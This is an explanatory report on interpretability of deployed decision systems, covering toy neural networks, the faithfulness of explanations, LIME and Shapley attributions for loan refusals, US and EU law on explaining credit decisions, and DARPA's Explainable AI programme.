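# Interpretability of deployed decision-making systems: the open problem, the research money and what can be verified

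## What it means to understand a learned decision system

Interpretability is the study of how a learned system produces its outputs, in terms that a person can understand and test. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Lenders use such systems to score applicants, US courts use them to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again, and engineers have trained them to keep aircraft from colliding. The people who build these systems can usually print out every number inside them, but mostly cannot say why a system rejected a particular loan application. Governments now pay for research into this problem, and the US military is a prominent funder.

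*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, traces the gap in understanding to how developers build these systems. They design a training process, and the system acquires its capabilities through it. The resulting system can function without anyone understanding it, and this is true of almost all such systems.

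### Where the rule comes from

Most of the difficulty concerns neural networks, which consist of many small computing units arranged in layers. A unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while the network computes new activations for every input.

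In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) work through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weighted sum plus the bias is 0.87. The sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns this into an activation of 0.70.

If the correct answer for this input was 0, the unit is off by 0.70. Training by gradient descent adjusts every weight in the direction that shrinks the error. For a unit of this type, the adjustment is the error times the weight's input times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 0.165, 0.258 and 0.893, the bias moves to 0.43, and the same input now yields 0.68. Training repeats this step over a great many examples. In a network with several layers, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each earlier weight contributed to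 the final error.

This procedure changes the weights only to reduce the error, so no weight has to mean anything. The learned rule is whatever arithmetic the final weights perform, which is sometimes strange. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do this with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

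### Four questions about one alarm

A network of three units is small enough to read in full. Jurafsky and Martin give one whose weights they simply stipulated, without training. Treat its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, as sensors that each report 0 or 1, and its output as an alarm that should sound when the sensors disagree. The network computes:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- alarm = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂)

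We can call it the counting network because h₁ adds the readings and h₂ is positive only when their total exceeds one. When both sensors are on, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1, and the alarm is 2 − 2 = 0.

A network with different weights can do the same job by comparing the two inputs. It computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the alarm is their sum.

| Sensor readings | Counting network: h₁, h₂ | Alarm | Comparing network: h₁, h₂ | Alarm |
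|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

People who ask why the alarm went off may want to know at least four different things. They may want to know what the system did, which they can find in a log. The readings were 0 and 1, and the alarm sounded. They may also want to know which inputs mattered. Flipping either reading would stop the alarm, so both mattered equally. The answers to these two questions are the same for both networks.

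The two networks work differently inside, since the counting network adds the sensor readings and the comparing network subtracts them. As a result, one may behave acceptably on new inputs when the other does not. Suppose the owner installs sensors that report any value between 0 and 1, and both read 0.5. The comparing network stays silent because the readings match. The counting network sounds a full alarm because its hidden activations are the same as when one sensor is on and the other is off.

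So an investigator could correctly identify what the system did and which inputs mattered in every case on record, and still not know that the alarm would fail. Knowing the mechanism helps a good deal, since anyone who reads the counting network's formulas can derive the failure at 0.5. Judging whether the system is acceptable also requires knowing how often such readings occur and the consequences of a false alarm, and neither fact is in the weights.

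Full-size systems show the same separation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes heat maps of the image regions that influenced a classifier. The map offered as evidence that a photograph contains a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map offered as evidence that it contains a transverse flute. Both maps may correctly locate the relevant pixels, but they don't show what the network does with those pixels.

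NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency, uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. Many researchers use the last two terms interchangeably, so calling a system "explainable" means very little unless it is clear whether the term refers to how or why the system reached a decision.

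*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues from the history of neuroscience that the question of mechanism has several parts. Information can be present inside a network without the network using it. A component can affect the output without anyone knowing what job it does, and a list of jobs doesn't explain how they fit together. In the counting network, forcing h₂ to zero makes the alarm read 2 when both sensors are on, so h₂ affects the output. Its job could be to detect that both sensors are on or to measure how far the total exceeds one, and only intermediate readings can distinguish the two.

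In larger systems, the other parts also adjust when researchers disable one. When researchers suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers. Hu and colleagues point to a similar effect in language models, where later components partly compensate after researchers remove an earlier one. The measured effect then combines what the removed part did with how the rest of the network responded.

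### Routes to an answer

One way to avoid the problem is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough that its own rules or weights serve as the explanation. Rudin compares COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors, with a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes. She reports that they are equally accurate. More broadly, she claims that for structured data with meaningful variables, choosing an interpretable model often sacrifices no significant accuracy. She grants that interpretability is much harder even to define for images, where deep learning has brought major performance gains.

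Post-hoc explanations use a separate procedure to account for the outputs of a finished model that wasn't built to be readable. The procedure is often feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for an output. These methods are convenient but can mislead. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a broad class of feature attribution methods can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves.

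Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer a neural network's computation. Researchers break the network into parts, propose a role for each, and test the proposal, usually by changing the part and observing the effect. The field is young and, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), does not yet have a shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

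Verification means checking a claim about a system against evidence that could have shown the claim to be false. The usual method is testing, in which an engineer runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. This shows how the system handles those inputs and, if they are well sampled, may show how it handles similar ones. The counting network passes all four tests possible with its original sensors.

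Formal verification is stricter because it requires a mathematical proof that a system meets a written property for every input in a stated set. One such property is that the alarm is zero whenever the two readings are equal, for all readings from 0 to 1. One line of algebra proves that the comparing network satisfies this property. The same attempt fails for the counting network and produces a counterexample, in which both readings are 0.5. Such a proof doesn't require an interpretation of the hidden units, but somebody must have written down the right property.

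### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

For a refused applicant or a judge, an explanation is a statement of why a system produced a particular output. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it describes the computation that produced that output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a re-arrest prediction with a persuasive rationale and takes the rationale for the model's real reasoning. It argues that if the rationale is false, the judge may be in the worst position of all.

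Nobody can therefore measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation seems good, or by showing that explanations improve people's work. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer.

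Matching a model's outputs is not enough to understand it either. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica journalists who, by her account, fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a simple model can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not use it. Rudin disputes what that evidence could support, but she does not claim to have shown that COMPAS is fair.

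*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) provides terms for this difference. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the model's. "The alarm sounds when the readings differ" is behaviourally faithful to the counting network as long as the sensors report only 0 or 1, but it is not explanatorily faithful because nothing in that network compares the readings.

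### What deployment adds

Once a system is in use, its inputs drift away from the ones its developers tried. Typing errors are one cause. Rudin notes that if 1% of entries contain a typo, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires, which have 130 entries each, will contain at least one mistake (about 73% if errors are independent). The training data may also have contained a shortcut that later inputs lack. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which would go unnoticed until someone submitted a photograph of a fish in water.

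Updates cause a different problem, because retraining changes the weights and an account of the old weights may not describe the new ones. If a vendor replaced the counting network with the comparing one, the alarm would still pass all four original tests, but the engineer's file on how it works would be wrong. NIST says more generally that it is hard to establish whether an opaque system has the properties people want, and harder to keep establishing it as the system changes.

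Understanding also matters for the people who must act on the output. COMPAS scores do not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must weigh it separately, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Military operators face the same kind of problem. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, a project funded by the US Air Force, covers synthetic weather radar maps for flight planning and assessments of cyber vulnerabilities. The laboratory concedes that current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

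Someone also has to answer for the result. NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency, and under its framework, an organisation's executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. An executive can approve such a decision without understanding the system, but the approval is then only about as reliable as the testing behind it.

### What would count as a solution

A method would solve the problem if its explanations were faithful, covered most of what the system does and predicted the system's behaviour in untested cases, and if people could check all of this on systems as large as those now in use.

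Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Rudin argues that if an explanation is wrong 10% of the time and a user cannot tell when, the user has no reason to trust either the explanation or the model. Jacovi and Goldberg reply in effect that perfect faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation simplifies the model. They want researchers to establish degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or regions of input. They also hold "inherently interpretable" models to the same standard, since someone still has to verify that claim. A graded standard meets Rudin's objection if it identifies the cases in which the explanation fails; an average over all cases is not enough for a parole decision. Researchers can measure faithfulness only indirectly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use proxies that rest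 on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

Coverage is easier to measure. In an older experiment described by Sharkey and colleagues, researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million candidate internal features. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The features therefore missed a good part of what GPT-4 had learned.

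Prediction is the most practical of the criteria. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as knowing enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses prediction to test explanations. An observer sees a model's answer to a question, with or without an explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should make the observer more accurate. The test doesn't require looking inside the model, but the score depends on which alterations the tester picks. For example, an observer who believed that the alarm compares its two sensors would score perfectly if every test input were a zero or a one.

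Examining a network's internals does not remove the ambiguity about how it works. In experiments on small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several distinct sub-networks that each reproduced the full network's behaviour without error. It also found several different algorithms that each matched the internal computation perfectly under the field's standard causal test. These networks were small enough to search thoroughly, and larger ones are harder to check. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes mechanistic methods as largely confined to small or simplified models and dependent on laborious work by specialists. It also finds no accepted metric for whether an interpretation is faithful, complete or useful, so two teams with rival accounts of the same model have no agreed way to settle who is right.

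## Explaining a refused loan

Lenders have to explain refusals even though researchers have not agreed on how to measure an explanation's faithfulness. A US lender that turns someone down must give that person specific reasons, and people in the European Union can demand an explanation of an automated credit score. Post-hoc methods can generate such reasons for almost any model, but researchers have proved that some of the most popular ones cannot be relied on to answer the questions an applicant is likely to ask.

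### What US lenders owe an applicant

The US duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains in *Latest CFPB Circular Regarding Artificial Intelligence and Credit Decisions* (2023) that Regulation B, which implements the act, requires creditors to give applicants a statement of reasons for any "adverse action", such as a refusal. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones, so a lender cannot just write that the applicant's score was too low.

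The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, addressed machine learning in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that lenders must give accurate reasons for rejecting someone even when their model is too opaque for them to identify those reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that creditors may not tick reasons on the agency's sample checklist unless those reasons accurately and specifically describe why they refused the loan.

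The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. They only set out how the agency read existing law, and the act and Regulation B still require a lender to give specific reasons, even if it says its model is unreadable. The law firm Venable adds in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that state enforcement and private lawsuits continue, and that courts may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents.

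### What European law adds

In the EU, the right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The leading case is about a €10-a-month phone contract, which an Austrian operator refused to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that heard her claim, the score the agency disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, so the explanation she received was apparently false.

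The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

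The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, which is hard for an applicant to check. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the formula, the values it had assigned to CK, and a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. With these, CK could have verified the explanation herself. The CJEU held that a company that pleads trade secrets or other people's privacy must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria cannot make it a general rule that trade secrets defeat the right. Still, in contested cases the explanation may be checked out of the applicant's sight, and the check will be limited by the technical help available to the judge.

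The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of a 2023 ruling, these include a credit agency's score if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to the consolidated text from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, Article 86 entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The lender owes this explanation even if a vendor built the model. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right, and a commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore remain secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 could matter more where a loan officer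 makes the final decision using a score.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the amended Article 113 reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. These systems include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Article 86 is not on the list of postponed provisions, so it still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. It is less clear whether anyone can use it yet, because the rules that classify these systems as high-risk also start in December 2027. A lender could argue that the Article 86 right does not cover any systems until then.

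### How LIME and Shapley values produce reasons

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one applicant with a linear formula. The software creates variants of the applicant by changing the inputs slightly, runs the model on each variant, and fits the formula to the scores, giving the closest variants the most weight. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. If the coefficient for debt is strongly negative, the lender reports debt as a reason.

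The result depends on how far the software nudges the applicant's figures. A model might, for example, add 20 points to the score of anyone whose debts are below 35% of income and otherwise ignore debt. For an applicant at 45%, variants within 5 percentage points all get the same score, so LIME gives debt a coefficient of zero. If the variants spread over 20 percentage points in each direction, some fall below 35% and the coefficient turns negative. An applicant given only the first explanation would not learn that paying off debt could help.

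Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players, and the payout is the gap between the applicant's score and that of a reference applicant. The calculation starts with the reference and swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score moves at each swap. Since the order of the swaps can matter, it averages over all possible orders. For input i out of n inputs, the Shapley value is:

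φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the model's score for a hybrid applicant with the real applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference's values for all others. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in score from swapping in the real applicant's value for i after those for the inputs in S.

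The resulting values always add up to the full gap between the two scores, a property called completeness. This makes them attractive for a refusal letter, since no part of the gap goes unexplained. Computing them exactly can take too long, because n inputs allow 2ⁿ hybrids. Ten inputs give 1,024, but a questionnaire with 130 entries, like that of COMPAS, would give about 10³⁹. SHAP, the best-known software for the purpose, estimates the values from samples and usually averages over many references from the training data.

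### One applicant with two main reasons

Suppose a model uses two inputs: A, the applicant's debt, and B, the length of their credit history. It gives an applicant a score of 20. The lender can compare this applicant with Maria, who scores 50, or with Tom, who scores 45. Running the model on the hybrids gives these scores:

| Values given to the model | Reference is Maria | Reference is Tom |
|---|---|---|
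| The reference's own debt and history | 50 | 45 |
| The applicant's debt, the reference's history | 40 | 45 |
| The reference's debt, the applicant's history | 50 | 30 |
| The applicant's own debt and history | 20 | 20 |

With Maria as the reference, the change in debt lowers the score by 10 points if it comes first (50 to 40) and by 30 points if it comes after the change in history (50 to 20). The average gives debt a Shapley value of −20. The change in history has no effect if it comes first and lowers the score by 20 points if it comes after debt, so its Shapley value is −10. Debt is therefore the main reason for the low score.

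With Tom as the reference, changing debt first leaves the score the same, and changing it after history lowers the score by 10 points, so debt gets an average of −5. Changing history lowers the score by 15 points if it goes first and by 25 if it goes after debt, for an average of −20. The main reason for the refusal is now the short credit history, even though the model and the applicant are the same and the arithmetic is correct both times.

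When the explanation averages over many references, it still depends on which references are in the sample. If half the sample resembles Maria and half resembles Tom, debt gets −12.5 and history −15. Debt becomes the main reason once more than 60% of the sample resembles Maria. A lender could therefore change the reason on its refusal letters without changing the model, and a dishonest one could pick a sample that hides an embarrassing reason.

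US law allows this. The official commentary to Regulation B lets a creditor identify the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average of those who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The two comparisons may identify different factors.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what change to the inputs would have led to a different decision. Software finds one by searching for inputs close to the applicant's own that the model would approve. It usually has to hold some inputs fixed, such as age, because the applicant can't change them. The CJEU thought this kind of explanation might be enough.

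Suppose the pass mark in the example is 42. If the applicant had Maria's level of debt and nothing else changed, the score would be 50 and the lender would approve the loan. If the applicant instead had a history as long as Tom's, the score would be 45, which also passes. Unlike a Shapley value, each statement is true of the model regardless of whom the lender regards as a typical customer, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it with a single run.

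It is difficult to choose which true statement to send, because several different changes could have led to approval. Software normally picks the smallest change, which requires a rule for how many euros of debt are equivalent to a year of credit history. Clearing the debt may be easy for an applicant with savings, while another would find it easier to wait. It may also be impossible to change one thing alone, for example if the applicant can only reduce the debt by closing their oldest account, which would shorten their credit history. The statement is also true only of the model that made the decision, so if the lender retrains the model before the applicant has paid off the debt, it may refuse them again.

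### What attribution methods provably cannot do

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers methods that are complete, as Shapley values are, and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the same credit as it would if the method were applied to its effect alone. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference to the case in question.

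Suppose a model scores people on income alone, the applicant scores 20, and the reference group averages 50. Completeness requires the method to give income a value of −30. That value would be the same whether a small raise would lift or lower the applicant's score, because it depends on the reference group, whose incomes may be far from the applicant's. The proof generalises this by showing that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, one can construct a model with both by changing how it scores people very different from the applicant.

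Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot tell such models apart. The theorem applies to tests that use only the attribution to check for some behaviour, such as whether more income would help. A test's sensitivity is how often it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is how often it reports no such behaviour when it is absent. In the worst case over all the models considered, the two add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

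The result requires that at least some of the reference group lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models be flexible enough to take the required shapes. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods explain them correctly. The result also describes the worst case, so a lender might hope that its own model is better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to test that hope on real data.

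The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image-based. One of the tabular datasets recorded credit approvals, and the networks trained on it reached about 80% accuracy. For 20 test cases per dataset, the researchers varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded whether raising it increased the output. They then checked whether each method's attributions could predict the correct direction. They also tested whether the attributions could predict if the model was sensitive to the input at all.

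SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, including LIME, did much better on some tabular datasets and no better than chance on others. On images, none of the methods did noticeably better than chance. The methods gave conflicting results for the same networks, and a user had no way of knowing beforehand which to trust. The paper cites an earlier example in which Sundararajan and Najmi found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave different attributions for one model, with no clear way to tell which was correct.

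A defender of SHAP could object that the experiments tested Shapley values as advice about what to change, when their purpose is to compare an applicant with a reference group. A value of −20 for debt may be a good summary of how the applicant differs from Maria. This objection has some force in the US, where lenders must give principal reasons under Regulation B and the commentary treats these as a comparison. It is much weaker in Europe if courts follow the CJEU's suggestion and look at how changed data would affect the decision. Applicants in either place are also likely to read "debt" on a refusal letter as advice to pay off debt, the inference that the theorem rules out. However, the experiments used only neural networks and don't show how well SHAP would work on a lender's decision trees.

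*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, describes another weakness, which appears when inputs are correlated. Suppose people with large debts also tend to have large card balances. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on debt, and another run an equally accurate model that relies mostly on card balance. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it is not stable. An explanation can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs unranked. The core proof takes four lines, and the preprint includes a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

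Such a check shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the lender has to find out whether its own models meet them. For gradient-boosted trees, a common choice for tabular data, the preprint derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two inputs with correlation ρ, or about 5 when ρ is 0.9. The experiments showed that this formula needed a correction. A lender that retrains its model every month could give the same applicant a different main reason for the refusal each time, with no change in the model's accuracy.

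### Rudin's alternative

Rudin advises against explaining opaque models and recommends using models that people can read instead. She argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, and that any other explanation is sometimes wrong. The opaque model is therefore worth keeping only if it is clearly more accurate. She doubts that it usually is for structured data, because a typical dataset allows so many models of nearly equal accuracy that at least one is often simple. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an interpretable one performs as well.

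Her best-known evidence is the three-rule model that matched COMPAS. An algorithm that searches for the most accurate short list of if-then rules produced it from records in Broward County, Florida. This is good evidence against COMPAS, since a court gains nothing from a secret formula that three public rules can equal. It is weaker evidence about lending. When an outcome is hard to predict, a complex model can add little accuracy, so it is unsurprising that a simple one matches it. A bank with millions of repayment records might predict more accurately with a complex model, and even a small gain could be worth a lot of money.

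Another reply is that Jacovi and Goldberg's demand that someone verify any claim to interpretability applies to scorecards too. A lender can also point out that a counterfactual describes the model's output for one case and does not approximate the model. If the lender has run the model on the changed inputs, that description is true, however opaque the model is. Rudin's dilemma is therefore a much weaker objection to counterfactuals than to LIME.

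Even a readable model does not settle the main reason for a refusal. Suppose an applicant gets 15 points for debt and 5 for credit history on a simple scorecard. All applicants average 25 and 10, so debt is the bigger shortfall. Applicants who only just passed average 18 and 12, so compared with them the bigger shortfall is credit history. Rudin's argument relies on there being many equally accurate models, which also means that a lender could have chosen a different readable model with different reasons. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, the imbalance between correlated inputs is most extreme in lasso regression, a technique known for producing short formulas.

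An applicant can read a scorecard to see every point they lost, work out what would have got them approved, and notice if the lender entered the wrong debt. None of the replies offers anything comparable for an opaque model. On ordinary application data, it seems reasonable to ask the lender to show how much more accurate the opaque model is before asking applicants to give up this ability to check a decision.

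### What a lender can truthfully certify

A lender can most safely make statements that it can check by running the model. It can certify which data the model received. It can also certify, for example, that the model that decided the case would have approved the loan if the applicant's debt had been €8,000 instead of €14,000, with all else equal. To prove this later, it has to keep the exact version of the model and the applicant's data. It should not promise that the next version will give the same result.

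The claim that debt was the main reason needs more care. The lender can certify it as the result of a named method and a named reference group. It should first repeat the calculation with other defensible groups and, if it retrains the model often, with other versions of the model. If the order of the reasons changes, as it did between Maria and Tom, the lender should list both, which Regulation B allows.

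A lender may also want to certify that an input, such as a postcode, made no difference. Direct testing can support this claim, but an attribution of zero cannot, because the model may still respond to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether changing ten inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The guarantee assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change. Decision trees and cut-off rules break that assumption because their scores jump, so the lender would have to test on both sides of every cut-off. Even then, the result covers only the tested input, not others that correlate with it, such as the applicant's bank branch.

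With an interpretable model, the lender can certify the whole rule, and the applicant can check it with a pencil.

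## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, invited researchers to build machine-learning systems that could explain their outputs to users such as intelligence analysts and drone operators. These users usually have to decide on the spot whether to trust a system's output. The resulting programme, Explainable AI (XAI), ran from May 2017 to 2021, and its teams tested explanations on about 12,700 people.

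### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes two users. One is an analyst whose software picks items of interest out of large collections of video, images and text, with many false alarms. The other is a test operator who must decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. DARPA wanted explanations that would help these users understand individual decisions, learn where the system is weak and predict what it would do next. Ideally, users could also correct the system's mistakes, though DARPA conceded that this was beyond most techniques of the time.

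DARPA suggested three ways to make AI systems explainable. Researchers could alter deep networks so that their internal features were easier to describe, or train a second network to write the explanations. They could instead use models that people can read, such as lists of rules. Or they could experiment on a finished model from outside and fit a readable approximation to it, as LIME does.

Eleven teams built systems, each pairing a model with an interface for presenting its explanations. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others on how to measure success. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. For the first 18 months the teams tested their systems on problems they chose. DARPA planned to follow this with 30 months of comparison on common problems set by the evaluator. By 2019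 DARPA seems to have relaxed this plan, since *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes second-phase problems that the developers and the evaluator would both select. If the teams worked on different problems, their results cannot show which technique works best.

The programme cost little by military standards. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) puts its cost at $11.1 million in fiscal year 2017. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. If Congress granted the full request, XAI cost about $73 million before its final fiscal year.

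### A graph without data

DARPA justified the programme by citing an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Gunning, who managed XAI, and Aha, of the Naval Research Laboratory, illustrate this tension with a graph on which decision trees are the easiest models to explain and the least accurate, while deep learning is the hardest to explain and the most accurate. They call the graph "notional", meaning that it isn't based on measurements. Rudin reprinted DARPA's version in her 2018 paper as a fictional depiction of the trade-off.

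The assumption that accuracy requires opacity affects which research seems worth funding. If it holds, the military needs tools for explaining opaque models, but if accurate models can often be readable, it is cheaper to look for a readable one first. DARPA hedged by funding a team at the University of Texas at Dallas to work on probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees. Most of the programme's test problems involved images, video, simulated vehicles or strategy games. Rudin grants that images are the hard case for readable models, so the graph is a better guide to DARPA's problems than to a bank's. But the graph is notional, so it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy would be lost by using a readable model on a particular task.

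### Guided Zoom

One funded team, led by the University of California, Berkeley, used explanations to improve accuracy. It built Guided Zoom to classify images whose classes look very similar, such as variants of an aircraft. An ordinary network first proposes candidate classes. An attribution method then locates the part of the image that supports each candidate, and the software compares this evidence with the evidence the network relied on in training. If the network usually recognises a bird species by its wing but now proposes that species because of the beak, the mismatch is a reason to prefer another candidate.

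Matt Turek, who by then led the programme at DARPA, reported the results in a July 2021 slide presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Errors on birds fell by about 15%.

Turek presents the technique as confirmation that the classifier relies on the right evidence. The figures support only the narrower claim that the evidence it locates contains information that can improve a prediction. The score could rise without anyone understanding the explanation. The project is still evidence against a simple reading of the trade-off graph, because the explanation technique and the accuracy improved together.

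### Teaching radiologists by example

The second project aimed to change what people know about a classifier. Researchers at Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on software that detects collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), a common battlefield injury, in chest images. Their system explains a classification by showing examples chosen by a method called Bayesian teaching.

The method relies on a simulated learner who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. To teach a conclusion θ, the software chooses a set of examples D with probability

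P(D | θ) ∝ P(θ | D) × P(D)

P(θ | D) is how strongly the learner would believe θ after seeing the set of examples D, and P(D) is the weight the set had beforehand. Sets that lead the learner to the right conclusion therefore come up more often.

Suppose the simulated learner thinks it equally likely that the classifier responds to a collapsed lung or to the tube that doctors insert to treat one. A positive image showing both leaves the learner at 50%. A positive image with a collapsed lung and no tube rules out the tube theory and takes the learner to 100% on the other. If the collapsed-lung theory is true and both images had the same weight beforehand, the software picks the second image two times out of three. The method depends on which theories the learner considers. If the classifier actually responds to a text label in the corner of the image and the learner never considers labels,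 the chosen examples can quickly teach a false theory.

According to Turek, radiologists in a user study could predict the algorithm's output more effectively than they could predict the condition. This is a sensible measure, because someone who can predict a classifier's output has learned something about it, perhaps including when it errs. But the slides include no comparison with radiologists who used the same classifier without the examples, so the result can't be credited to the examples.

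### What the user studies found

The evaluation framework did provide for such comparisons. Gunning and Aha list four conditions: the new system with explanations, the same system without them, the same system with only partial explanations, and, as a control, a standard system that could not explain itself. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanations, because both use the same model. Without that comparison, a team might credit its explanations with a gain that came from a better model.

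The framework also separated several outcomes. Evaluators would check the explanations against quality criteria and ask users how satisfied they were. They would also test whether users could predict the system's behaviour in new situations, did their own task better, and knew when to trust the system.

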